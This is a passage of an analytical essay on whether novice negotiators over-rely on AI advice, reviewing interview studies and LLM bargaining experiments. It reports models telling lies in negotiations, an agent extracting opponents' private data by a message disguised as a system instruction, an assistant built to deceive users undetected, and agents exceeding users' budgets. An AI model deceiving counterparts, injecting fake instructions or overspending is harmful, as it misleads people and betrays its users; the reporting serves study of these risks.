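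One negotiator suggested sorting ChatGPT's output into three groups: points that confirm what the negotiator already knows, points that are wrong or incomplete, and points that need to be verified. The last group becomes a list of questions to settle during the talks. This sorting takes some knowledge of the case, and a novice may not recognise which points are wrong or incomplete.

One negotiator told Ma and colleagues that their team had verified information whenever there was a doubt. Another said they always talked to other people before acting on ChatGPT's analysis. The first habit works only if the user notices that something looks wrong, and a newcomer may not see anything odd about giving a commander a patient list. The second doesn't depend on noticing a problem, so a novice could adopt it on her first day if she has a colleague to call and enough time.

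Several experienced negotiators were not very worried about factual mistakes. Disputes over facts are normal in their work, and one said that even a wrong answer from AI could be useful because it challenged their ideas. Another was more worried that both sides might believe they agreed on a fact when they didn't. A false entry in the Island of Agreement's list of accepted facts could cause this problem, and a negotiator who opened the talks with that entry would be relying on an agreement that didn't exist.

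Their confidence may be justified, but nobody tested it. One participant said that, as far as they knew, no error in anything they had produced had led to complications. That is weak evidence, because negotiators rarely learn the consequences of their mistakes. The physicians in the experiment described earlier also had expertise, but they still gave up correct answers when wrong advice came with a citation. Ma and colleagues call for research on whether negotiators can avoid over-relying on AI.

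At least one negotiator became less cautious with practice. They had worried about confidentiality at first, but found ChatGPT so useful that they began to paste in transcripts and ask for summaries. They still kept security protocols and confidential documents out of it. Ma and colleagues warn that people may disclose sensitive information as they grow comfortable with the tool, especially as many don't know whether others can see what they enter. More experience with AI may therefore make users better at writing requests but careless about what they share.

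### The fear that novices will believe it

The worry about beginners comes mainly from one participant's remark to Ma and colleagues: "I'm more concerned about novice negotiators using ChatGPT and assuming it's correct." The participant thought experienced humanitarian negotiators had enough "buffers" to avoid major mistakes, and added that they might have been overconfident themselves without a strong background in due diligence. The 2024 version of the paper attributes the remark to P6 and the 2025 version to P2, but the 2025 participant list shows more than 25 years' experience for both.

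The paper also reports that other participants shared this worry and thought novices would struggle to identify and counteract bias in the models' answers. This is plausible, since people who know less have less to check advice against. But it is the view of experienced people describing others, and they may be comparing a typical beginner with themselves at their best. Their opinion deserves some weight because senior negotiators train and supervise newcomers, but it can't show how often novices accept wrong advice, or whether senior negotiators accept it less often.

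Ma and colleagues do not separately analyse the four people with two years' experience or less, though this could have offered a first comparison with more experienced negotiators. The paper quotes two of the four, and both sound cautious. P7 hesitated to use AI output directly because errors could have serious consequences in dealings with people. P10 said AI wrote so well that its mistakes were hard to identify, and suggested that a diagram might make them easier to see.

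These remarks count against the idea that beginners assume the machine is right. But they come from only two people, and knowing about the risk of over-reliance doesn't always prevent it. It is also uncertain how many years of experience the speaker of each quotation had, since at least one quotation is attributed to different participants in different versions.

All four of the less experienced negotiators used AI at least a few times a week, compared with two of the five who had been negotiating for 20 years or more. With such small numbers, this difference may be due to chance.

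Some interviewees feared that negotiators of all levels would gradually lose skills by relying on language models. One compared the models with satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination without their noticing the roads. Another used ChatGPT for summaries but worried about no longer engaging with the analysis. Beginners would have trouble learning the skills in the first place. Someone who has never built an Iceberg by hand may do well with the tool until it makes a mistake they can't correct.

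### The hope that a tool will level the field

P5, who also had more than 25 years' experience, argued that if only experts could produce frameworks such as the Island of Agreement, a negotiation's success would depend on those experts alone. With the tool, P5 said, teams could work better and faster, and "they don't need the huge experience in negotiation". Ma and colleagues concluded that such a tool may help to close the gap between novices and experts.

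The comment was about preparing for talks. A beginner may get a well-organised plan in minutes and still handle the meeting badly. P5 also described drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks, until the counterpart trusted P5 enough to discuss the real issues. Another participant, with ten years' experience, said a strategy from the tool would be "just a document" to someone without negotiation skills.

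Experts could gain from the tool too. One negotiator with more than 25 years' experience said that much of this analysis normally stayed in their head and was easier to use when written out. Another, with 20 years' experience, wanted more freedom to edit the output directly. If the tool helps experts find better compromises, the gap between them and novices may not shrink. Ma and colleagues expect that expert negotiators will continue to do well, and that novices may not reach their level without tools built around expert practice.

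Some interviewees' hopes for AI concerned training more than advice. One, who had 37 years' experience and had lost 22 colleagues to violence, said there were now so many conflicts that negotiators no longer had 10 or 20 years to learn. They thought AI might help newcomers build skills without facing hostile environments. Another wanted a collection of past cases from many organisations, because their own had negotiated with the same people 20 years earlier and had since lost that knowledge. Such a collection would give novices some of the regional knowledge they lack, if the organisations could remove confidential details.

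Past cases can also mislead. One interviewee's team studied negotiations that colleagues had described as similar, but found them unrealistic for its own situation. A newcomer who gets a precedent from an AI would also have to judge whether it fits, while knowing less about either place.

### Why the sessions could not test these claims

In the second study, participants planned two cases and gave their opinions, but did not negotiate. The team did not score their plans or compare experts' results with novices'. The study therefore has none of the averages needed to show whether the tool narrows the gap, which are those for novices and experts, each with and without the tool.

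Even the comparison with ChatGPT is uncertain, because every participant used ChatGPT before the tool. This order was sensible, since the tool might have taught them to break the task into steps and so changed how they used ChatGPT. But it also meant that they had already practised the planning task when they reached the tool, and some of the tool's apparent advantage may come from that practice.

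The tool also differed from ChatGPT by providing both the templates and the prompts that filled them in, so the sessions can't show how much of its value came from the templates and how much from the software. Negotiators can get the templates without AI. ICRC's *CCHN Negotiator Handbook* describes a printable set of these planning tools with step-by-step instructions. A beginner who filled in the paper forms with a colleague might gain much of the same structure and would learn more about the case, though it would take longer.

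Participants also received a finished case file, which real negotiators usually have to write themselves. One interviewee said they might note down only two points after a phone call, and that some confidential meetings produced no notes at all. Experienced negotiators know which rumours, family ties and old disputes belong in the file, and a novice may leave them out. Supplying the file therefore removed a step where experience probably helps a great deal.

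The participants may not be typical either. The team recruited them through a negotiators' mailing list, and 18 of the 61 people who answered the survey for the second part of the study went on to participate. People willing to spend an hour on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Participants also gave their opinions of the tool to the team that had built it, so some may have softened their criticism.

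Claude Bruderlein, a co-author of the paper, has a professional interest in the subject. He shares the copyright in the CCHN manual from which the templates come and, according to Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *On the Use of AI in Frontline Negotiation*, founded Frontline Associates, a network of negotiators. To limit such influence, the paper's negotiator co-author took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Ma and colleagues present their claims about novices cautiously and plan experiments in which negotiators use these tools in simulated talks.

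### Advice and training since 2025

Newer guidance for practitioners also cautions against uncritical use. The Finnish mediation organisation CMI (2026) says it will use AI only where it demonstrably adds value to human-led peacemaking. Its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* warn that AI output reflects biases and political agendas, and that people must use it critically and not treat it as authoritative.

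That advice is sound, but it helps an expert more than a beginner, who may not know which claims to doubt. A beginner needs less judgement to follow a specific rule, such as calling a named colleague before offering the other side any information about patients.

Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision-making in humanitarian work* (2026) notes that aid workers who use AI face ethical decisions, often without formal guidance. Some specialised training is for experienced negotiators and diplomats, such as Frontline Associates' advanced course, which covers AI for planning and debriefing and a "Socratic mode". The name suggests an AI that questions users about their plans instead of giving them answers. This might suit novices too, but they would have to recognise when their own answers were poor.

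Outside the laboratory, climate negotiators from nine African countries have also tried structured preparation with AI. They used it in Bonn in July 2025 to organise their priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Delegates to climate talks can face more than 100,000 pages of material, often with little support. Small delegations may lack staff and time more than experience, so a tool that sorts documents could help their veterans as much as their newcomers.

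A larger body of testimony may come from the AI Negotiation Forum, a conference that Frontline Associates, Harvard and other partners organise. The first, in January 2026, was meant to map the use of AI in negotiation, according to *Navigating Negotiation and Diplomacy in the Age of AI* (AI Negotiation Forum, 2025). For the second, in January 2027, the Forum scheduled a global survey of practitioners for October and November 2026, followed by consultations and focus groups. One of its questions is what happens to human judgement and negotiating experience as AI becomes part of professional practice. The survey could reach many more people than the Harvard interviews did, including some who are new to the work, but novices can't report wrong suggestions they accepted without noticing.

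## How sound the models' negotiating advice is

A beginner who accepts everything a chatbot suggests will over-rely at most 2% of the time if one suggestion in fifty is wrong, and up to a third of the time if one in three is. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so a study that counts only what people accept can't measure how much they over-rely. The kind of error also matters, because anyone can catch a wrong sum with a calculator, but a beginner may not recognise a weak opening offer.

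Most tests measure how well models bargain, which is a different skill from advising. In these tests the model is a delegate, which negotiates in someone's place. The aid worker at the checkpoint uses her chatbot as an advisor, which proposes moves for her to make. She could also use it as a coach, which comments on a message she has drafted. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* also treats negotiating for people and coaching them as separate roles. The tests are still relevant to advice, because a model that bargains badly may recommend the same moves to a user.

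### Small models sold at the lowest price

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each model played both sides 100 times. Human pairs in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000, midway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum, which gives the buyer the whole $10,000 between the limits. The other two, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, settled at about $226,300 and $228,500.

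As sellers, three of the four models often disclosed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. A first-time home seller who did the same could get about $5,000 less than sellers in the human pairs, and might never find out.

The finding about opening offers is less secure. Shah and colleagues report that the models' buyers opened at $225,000, the very edge of the zone, while people opened near the middle. But these figures come from a curve fitted to each series of offers:

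y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x, the offers centre on d, b is half the total movement, a is the pace of concessions and c sets when concessions come fastest. Shah and colleagues treat d as the opening offer, although the curve starts at d − b tanh(c). By their measure, human buyers opened at $230,500 and human sellers at $229,500, so the buyers would have offered more than the sellers asked. The settlement prices don't depend on the curve.

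In other versions of the sale, the team varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. When the models also had details about the house, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at $235,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A seller with another buyer waiting needs different advice from one who has to move out this month, but a first-time seller may not know enough to object if she gets the same advice in either case.

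### Stronger models bargain well but still make mistakes

Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small ones. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set GPT-5 against MBA students finishing a negotiation course. As the buyer in 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gain. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, a lead over GPT-5 small enough to be chance. The students had just been coached on that kind of negotiation, so GPT-5 probably bargains better than most people who would turn to a chatbot for help.

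The team also had a model negotiate another job offer with a copy of itself and measured the two sides' joint gain. In one version, the model had the extra tasks of tracking what each side wanted and planning its tactics for each round. The table gives the joint gain on a scale where higher is better.

| Negotiators | Without extra steps | With extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of MBA students | 0.874 | not tested |
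| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The steps helped the weaker models most, which is what people hope structured tools will do for novices. But in negotiations with several issues, only 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were accurate with the steps, compared with 80% without them, perhaps because the steps gave it more to keep track of. The strongest models did not have this problem. GPT-5.2, for example, made no arithmetical errors with or without the steps.

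Even models that bargained well often made false claims. The team measured lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50% when price was the only issue and 23% when there were several. If a chatbot invents a rival offer in a salary email, the applicant sends that false claim to the employer. An experienced negotiator would expect the employer to ask for details of the offer, but a first-time applicant may not.

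Some models also accepted deals worse than walking away. ERNIE 4.5 kept to its walk-away point only 95% of the time, even though the researchers had already screened out models that failed to leave when no acceptable deal existed. Models that haven't been screened this way may do worse.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar problem in supply contracts. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A user who has worked out her walk-away point can catch this error fairly easily, but a beginner may not have done so.

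A model's tendency to favour one side is harder to notice. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, buyers took an average of 40% of the gain from a deal with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If these tendencies carry over into advice, Qwen may give sellers advice that is too generous to buyers. Neither an inexperienced nor an experienced seller could tell from a single answer, though the experienced seller would have a better idea of what price to expect.

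Newer models still pay more than they need to. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models ran simulated businesses, none bargained a supplier down to its lowest price. Claude Opus 4.7 won 81% of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 won 60%. If the Honda's asking price were $14,000 and the seller's limit $12,500, they would pay about $12,800 and $13,100 respectively. Few human buyers would reach the limit either, so the difference between the models is more informative than their failure to reach it. When they bought the same item again from the same supplier, 16 of the 18 models also paid more than their own earlier prices would suggest.

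Models also differ in how boldly they open. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at around twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and took 73% of the gain, but it failed to reach a deal more often than any other seller. A novice who copies a firm strategy may not realise she is accepting a higher risk of no deal.

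These tests suggest that the strongest models of 2026 rarely miscalculate or accept a loss when they know what each outcome is worth. Beginners are poorly placed to catch the remaining weaknesses, such as false claims and a lean towards one side. A newer Yale analysis covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the announcement doesn't identify the models or the winner.

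### The model or the instructions

If a good result depends mainly on the model, a beginner can get much of an expert's advantage by using a better one. But if it depends on the prompt, experienced negotiators may keep their lead by writing better prompts.

An international competition shows how much instructions can matter. Participants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, according to an early account of the competition, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The winning prompt made its agent prepare before each negotiation by weighing the issues and setting walk-away thresholds, much as negotiation courses teach people.

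Friendly, empathetic agents reached more deals than cold ones and, in negotiations over several issues, earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmer agents earned less. Advice to be warm is therefore better for someone who fears that the talks will collapse than for someone who already expects a deal and wants better terms.

One successful agent got its opponents to reveal private information by sending them a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked them to list their offers from the opening to the best and final one. A user who pastes the other side's emails into a chatbot might expose it to similar hidden instructions, although the competition didn't test advisors.

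Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model matters more than its instructions. In *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for employees. Telling them to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the company accounted for the higher prices asked by the sellers who gave that instruction. In *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, and the company found over dozens of reruns that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

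These findings are compatible, because the MIT competition used only one model and so couldn't compare the effect of instructions with that of the model. The instructions in *Project Deal* were also mostly about manner, such as being friendly or driving a hard bargain, whereas the winning prompt in the competition set out a method of preparation. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which everyone's agent used the same model, yet the results reflected, and even amplified, differences between the people who wrote the prompts. Giving everyone the same model may therefore not remove the experience gap.

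### Whether the user with the weaker agent would notice

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real consumer products, including cars, electronics and houses. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than they did when the two agents were equally capable, and sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025).

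The 14% loss is a share of profit, so it can be small relative to the price. If a dealer buys a car for $12,500 and would sell it for $13,200 with an agent as good as the buyer's, losing 14% of the $700 profit costs $98. The researchers measured the effect of unequal agents only in 39 cases where every pairing of models had reached a deal, so their comparison leaves out losses from failed talks. The weak models were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models, all much weaker than current ones.

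Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. Even when agents stayed within budget, a larger budget led them to settle sooner and get smaller discounts, although they had been told to find the lowest price. A model giving advice might make the same mistake if a user tells it the most she can pay. She would notice a suggested price above her budget, but probably not one that was within it and higher than necessary.

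*Project Deal* tested whether people notice when their AI agent is weaker. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and ran four versions of the same market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which were large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

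The employees rated the deals about equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen their results from all four markets, which a real user would not, but they were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales and may have cared more about getting something they liked than about saving $2.

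These participants worked for an AI company and presumably had more AI experience than most people. Anthropic didn't compare experienced negotiators with inexperienced ones, so the experiment shows that people can fail to notice a disadvantage, but not that novices are more likely to miss it.

A master's thesis comes closer to the case of someone taking advice. Voo (2026) gave some negotiators an assistant, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that was designed to undermine them. They were significantly less successful, and those who asked it for advice consistently failed to detect the deception. An ordinary chatbot's unintended mistakes may be just as hard to spot.

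### Missing facts and one-sided accounts

A model's advice is limited by what it knows about the user. Before *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask more questions later. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

For *Project Swap*, employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings matched the employees' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, rather than because they traded badly.

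In the sessions Ma and colleagues ran, ChatGPT didn't ask for missing facts. A beginner who mentions only the price may therefore get worse advice from the same model than an expert who also describes her alternatives, deadlines and earlier refusals.

A model giving advice also gets its information about the other side only from the user. Suppose a job candidate writes that the employer "won't move", when the recruiter said that salaries were fixed until April. A model negotiating directly with the recruiter would have had the original message and could have asked about the start date or a review in April. A model that relies on the candidate's summary may tell her to accept the offer or leave. Pasting in the recruiter's exact words would help, but she has to realise that they matter.

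Excessive agreement is more dangerous when a model hears only the user's side of a negotiation. If a job candidate is convinced that the employer is bluffing, nothing in the conversation contradicts her, and an agreeable model may help her plan an ultimatum. In a study by Bo and colleagues, students followed more bad advice when the chatbot was agreeable, but they were fixing computer programs, not negotiating. Simulated bargaining between models can't measure this problem because there is no user for the model to agree with.

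### Pay advice that depends on who asks

Advice can also change with facts that shouldn't matter. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked language models for salary negotiation advice while varying the description of the user. The descriptions barely affected the models' scores on a general knowledge test but markedly changed the pay advice. Models often suggested that women ask for less than men with the same background. The researchers point out that a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations may already have such details without the user mentioning them.

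This bias is hard to spot in a single answer, because a woman who gets a low figure doesn't see the figure a man would have been given, and the reasons offered for hers may sound sensible. Someone who knows the going rate for the job could recognise that the figure is low, but a skilled negotiator from another field might not. A beginner could compare the figure with published salaries, or ask again in a fresh conversation without personal details. The models in this audit are older, and current ones may behave differently.

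### Why a good bargainer may be a poor advisor

Simulations usually give the model the value of every outcome. Liang and Xu's prompts included the formulas for each side's profit, and the negotiators in *PieArena* knew how many points each term was worth to them. Zhu, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that real users often find it hard to state their preferences this way, and that some trades, such as money against safety, are taboo. The aid worker can't assign points to her patients' names. She needs help to see that she shouldn't negotiate over the list of names at all, and a high score in a simulated job negotiation doesn't show that a model would give her that help.

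A model acting as a delegate also makes every move and can adjust after each reply. Someone who takes only an opening offer from a chatbot has to handle the other side's reply alone. GPT-5 won its 60% of the gain over several rounds. A first-time buyer who copied its opening price might give away the advantage in the next message, while an experienced buyer would know better how to follow it up.

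A model may also advise better than it bargains. GPT-4.1-mini often disclosed the lowest price it would accept when it played the seller, but it might still tell a human seller to keep hers secret, since that is standard advice in negotiation guides. The house-sale test doesn't show whether it would, because nobody in it asked the model for advice.

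## Bargaining experiments in which people could consult an AI

When people can consult a model while they bargain with each other, researchers can see whether they ask, what they do with the answer and whether the deal improves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three with help from an AI advisor, coach or delegate. All three used the same model, so differences between them should come from how people could use the model.

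### How the chip game works

Each of the three players starts with chips of several colours. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but the players have different private values for the other colours. On each turn one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, when each player has made three offers, and the players keep any value they have gained.

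Suppose a player values red chips at 10 cents each, her opponent values them at 40 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If she trades seven reds for three greens, she gives up 70 cents and receives $1.50, a gain of 80 cents. Her opponent gives up $1.50 for chips worth $2.80 to him, a gain of $1.30. He should refuse an even swap of three reds for three greens, although it looks fairer, because he would lose 30 cents.

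A group's score is its total gain divided by the largest gain its chips and values allowed. If the best possible trades would gain $10 and the group gains $6, it scores 0.6. In an earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, groups without AI averaged 0.537. Those players tended to propose small, even swaps, which limited their gains.

Players made the final move themselves when they used the advisor or the coach. The delegate acted for them, and they could read its reasons but not stop it. Each group played one game with each kind of help, in random order. Players could choose on every turn whether to use the AI, and their opponents couldn't see when they did.

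The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a long prompt about strategy. In simulated games among three copies of it, the groups averaged 0.595. This is only 0.058 above the human average and leaves 40% of the possible gain unclaimed, though Zhu and colleagues call it superhuman. Both averages have a margin of ±0.024. If these margins are standard errors, as the spread of scores in the new experiment suggests, an ordinary comparison of the averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it is uncertain whether the model does better than people at all.

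### Only the delegate may have helped

After the three games, players said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The table compares their choices with the change in group scores relative to Qian's groups without AI.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Offers made with its help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
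| Change in group score | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| p-value after correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The other 21.4% of players wanted no AI at all. Many of those who chose the advisor liked having suggestions while staying in control.

Three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a low p-value by chance, so the correction multiplies the lowest of the three p-values by three. This raises the delegate's result from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The delegate's benefit is therefore promising but needs to be tested in another experiment.

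The advisor's result is just as uncertain. With a standard error of 0.040, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.07 and +0.08, from real harm to a gain about as large as the delegate's. Even if every player had copied the advisor on every turn and the groups had scored 0.595, as the model did in simulation, an experiment with this standard error would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement.

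The groups with delegates also did better than the model did alone, scoring about 0.62, although the players made more than half of their offers themselves. Removing people from the decision therefore can't fully explain the groups' result. Luck may have contributed, or people and delegates may have complemented each other.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a player gained by delegating. They divided the average gain per player, 0.028, by the 64.6% of players who delegated at least one offer, which gave 0.043. This method assigns the whole gain to the players who delegated. But players who never delegated an offer averaged 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players without AI, so those who delegated were only 0.022 above the no-AI average. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate mixes the effect of a player's own delegate with the effect of other players'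 delegates.

Players who didn't delegate scored well, which is mildly reassuring for a novice who faces an opponent with an AI. The delegates did not seem to profit at unaided players' expense, perhaps because their larger offers gave everyone more to trade. But the unaided players may have scored well because better bargainers preferred to play for themselves. Everyone in the group also had access to the same model. Models differed in Anthropic's office market, where sellers with the stronger model got an average of $24.18 from buyers with the weaker one and $18.63 from buyers with the stronger one, though the items may also have differed.

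### What players did with the advice

In each mode, between 28% and 38% of players never used the AI to make an offer. Players used it less often to answer other people's offers, on 26% to 29% of occasions, and this share fell as the game went on. Players who said beforehand that they trusted AI used it more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.25.

Of the players who asked the advisor for an offer, 70.6% sent it unchanged. When players edited an offer, 49.1% made the trade smaller and 37.1% made it larger. The average edit removed about half a chip, a slight change given that AI-assisted offers contained 12 or 13 chips on average.

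Players took less notice of the coach. Only 30.5% changed an offer after reading its comments, and players kept their decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the coach disagreed, because a player who keeps a draft offer that the coach praised isn't ignoring advice. If the 96% covers only cases where the coach recommended the opposite decision, players rarely followed its advice to switch. If it covers every case, the coach may have agreed with most decisions.

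Zhu and colleagues explain the delegate's advantage by a "human filter": players with an advisor or coach ignored or weakened good suggestions, while the delegate's offers went directly to the other players. This filtering did occur, but it was not much stronger with the advisor than with the delegate. Players asked the advisor for 54.9% of their offers. If they sent 70.6% of those unchanged, about 39% of all offers in advisor games came directly from the model, compared with 48.5% in delegate games. A difference of ten percentage points seems too small to explain why the delegate worked and the advisor didn't.

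The larger difference was in the offers that players made without AI. When accepted, these offers created an average joint gain of $3.11 in delegate games and $2.68 in advisor games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bold offers improved everyone's trading. If so, players should have gained more when their opponents used AI more often, but the team found no clear relationship.

### Whether players were wrong to ignore it

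Ignoring advice is under-reliance only if the advice was better than what the player did instead. Zhu and colleagues show that accepted trades created more joint gain when the person who proposed them had used AI. But an offer that everyone refuses produces no gain and uses up one of a player's three chances. The paper's figures can be used to calculate the average gain per offer, including refused offers, by multiplying the share of offers accepted by the average gain from an accepted trade.

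| Offers | Accepted | Joint gain per accepted trade | Joint gain per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor games, AI used | 40.3% | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Advisor games, no AI used | 49.8% | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach games, AI used | 52.8% | $2.90 | $1.53 |
| Coach games, no AI used | 49.6% | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate games, AI used | 45.9% | $3.29 | $1.51 |
| Delegate games, no AI used | 50.7% | $3.11 | $1.58 |

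Offers from the advisor and the delegate were worth more than offers made without help, but other players refused them more often, so they brought the group about the same amount. Only the coach's users seem to have gained more per offer than people without help, and that difference could be due to chance.

The table treats the acceptance rates as the share of players' own offers that others accepted. Zhu and colleagues describe them as how often players accepted other people's offers, but the counts fit the first reading. Players made 729 offers in each mode, and multiplying that number by the acceptance rates gives almost exactly the number of completed trades: 324 with the advisor, 372 with the coach and 352 with the delegate.

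Players also chose when to use the AI. If they asked for help mainly in difficult positions, the table makes the AI look worse than it was. The table also doesn't show how players divided the gain from each trade, and those who used the AI may have kept a larger share.

Still, the table weakens the claim that players were foolish to edit or ignore the advice. In the simulations, the model traded with copies of itself, which showed no particular preference for even swaps, whereas people do prefer them. A player who trims a bold offer may therefore have a good sense of what her opponents will accept. The aid worker at the checkpoint might have similar reasons for softening a chatbot's proposal to the commander.

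The experiment therefore provides some evidence of under-reliance, mainly because so many people never tried a tool that did well in simulation. It provides no evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers gave players the best advice they could and never planted a bad suggestion. Players sent 70.6% of the advisor's offers unchanged. If they did the same with bad offers, their main protection would be that they used their own judgement on the other turns.

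### Delays, small stakes and hidden AI

Zhu and colleagues think players used the advisor and coach less because the AI was slow. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took about 10.5 seconds to reply. Those using the advisor or coach then had to read the reply and decide what to do, while those using the delegate only had to wait. A job candidate who has a weekend to answer an offer might ask for more help and check it more carefully.

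The stakes were also small. Players earned $10 for taking part and an average bonus of $4.50. Based on the paper's figures, having a delegate was worth roughly 60 cents a game to each player. Because the bonus was the average of three games, this added about 20 cents to a player's pay for each game. Someone who enjoys making her own decisions might reasonably give up that amount to do without the AI. At a checkpoint, she would have much more reason to use good advice, and also much more to lose from bad advice.

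The groups without AI came from the earlier experiment, so the team did not randomly assign players to the two conditions. The rules, pay and recruitment were the same, but the players may have differed, or people may have become more used to AI between the two experiments. The new study recruited 324 people and dropped every group in which someone failed to finish, leaving 243. Zhu and colleagues found no clear difference in trust or prior experience between the people they kept and those they dropped.

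Hiding the AI from opponents let them judge an offer on its terms, but in real negotiations people may suspect or know that a message came from a model. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a three-player experiment that labelled some opponents "AI" and others "Human". In two-player agreements, participants kept an average of 5.37 points with a partner labelled "AI" and 5.26 with one labelled "Human". After adjustment the difference was 0.18 points, which could be chance. It points towards a small penalty for negotiators who are thought to be AI. A novice who copies a chatbot's wording may be more likely to face this penalty than an expert who rewrites the message in her own style, although the experiment didn't test this.

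### What the chip game says about experience

Before playing, participants rated their experience of similar games or tasks from 1 to 5. Zhu and colleagues report these ratings only by the kind of help people preferred afterwards. The averages were 2.42 for people who preferred the delegate, 2.34 for the advisor, 2.26 for the coach and 2.25 for no AI. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error, so experience doesn't seem to have affected which kind of help people preferred.

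People who wanted no AI were the least confident beforehand, averaging 3.63 out of 5, while the other groups averaged between 4.00 and 4.25. This is the opposite of what researchers often expect, which is that confident people reject advice. The people who wanted no AI also found the games less tiring. Some of them distrusted AI itself. One wrote that they didn't trust "AI bots" and could make better decisions alone. Low confidence may therefore not lead a beginner to accept whatever a chatbot suggests.

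The paper doesn't report whether experienced players used the AI more often, edited its offers differently or gained less from it, though the team has the ratings needed to check. The results would concern people who had played similar games, which is very different from having negotiated with armed groups for ten years. Trading chips requires no knowledge of a region or a branch of law, and players know exactly what each chip is worth to them.

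Groups averaged 0.556 in their first game and 0.611 in their third. This rise of 0.055 could be chance, but it is about as large as the model's lead over people in simulation. If the rise is real, two games of practice helped beginners about as much as replacing them with the model would have. Some of the improvement might also have come from watching the AI, which every group could use in all three games.

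### Executives who prepared with a language model

Rana and colleagues studied 120 senior executives, who had much longer to think than the minute allowed in the chip game. Training in how to use a language model for negotiation took two and a half hours, and executives with access to a model then had 60 minutes to prepare with it. They used it to think about the other side's interests, rehearse the talks and plan answers to objections. The negotiation lasted 35 minutes, with one three-minute break in which they could consult the model again.

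The podcast episode *The Future of Negotiation*, from AI meets Negotiation Expertise, claims that when only one side had a model, buyers gained 48.2% more and sellers 40.6% more "compared to their counterparts". It also claims that when both sides had one, joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI.

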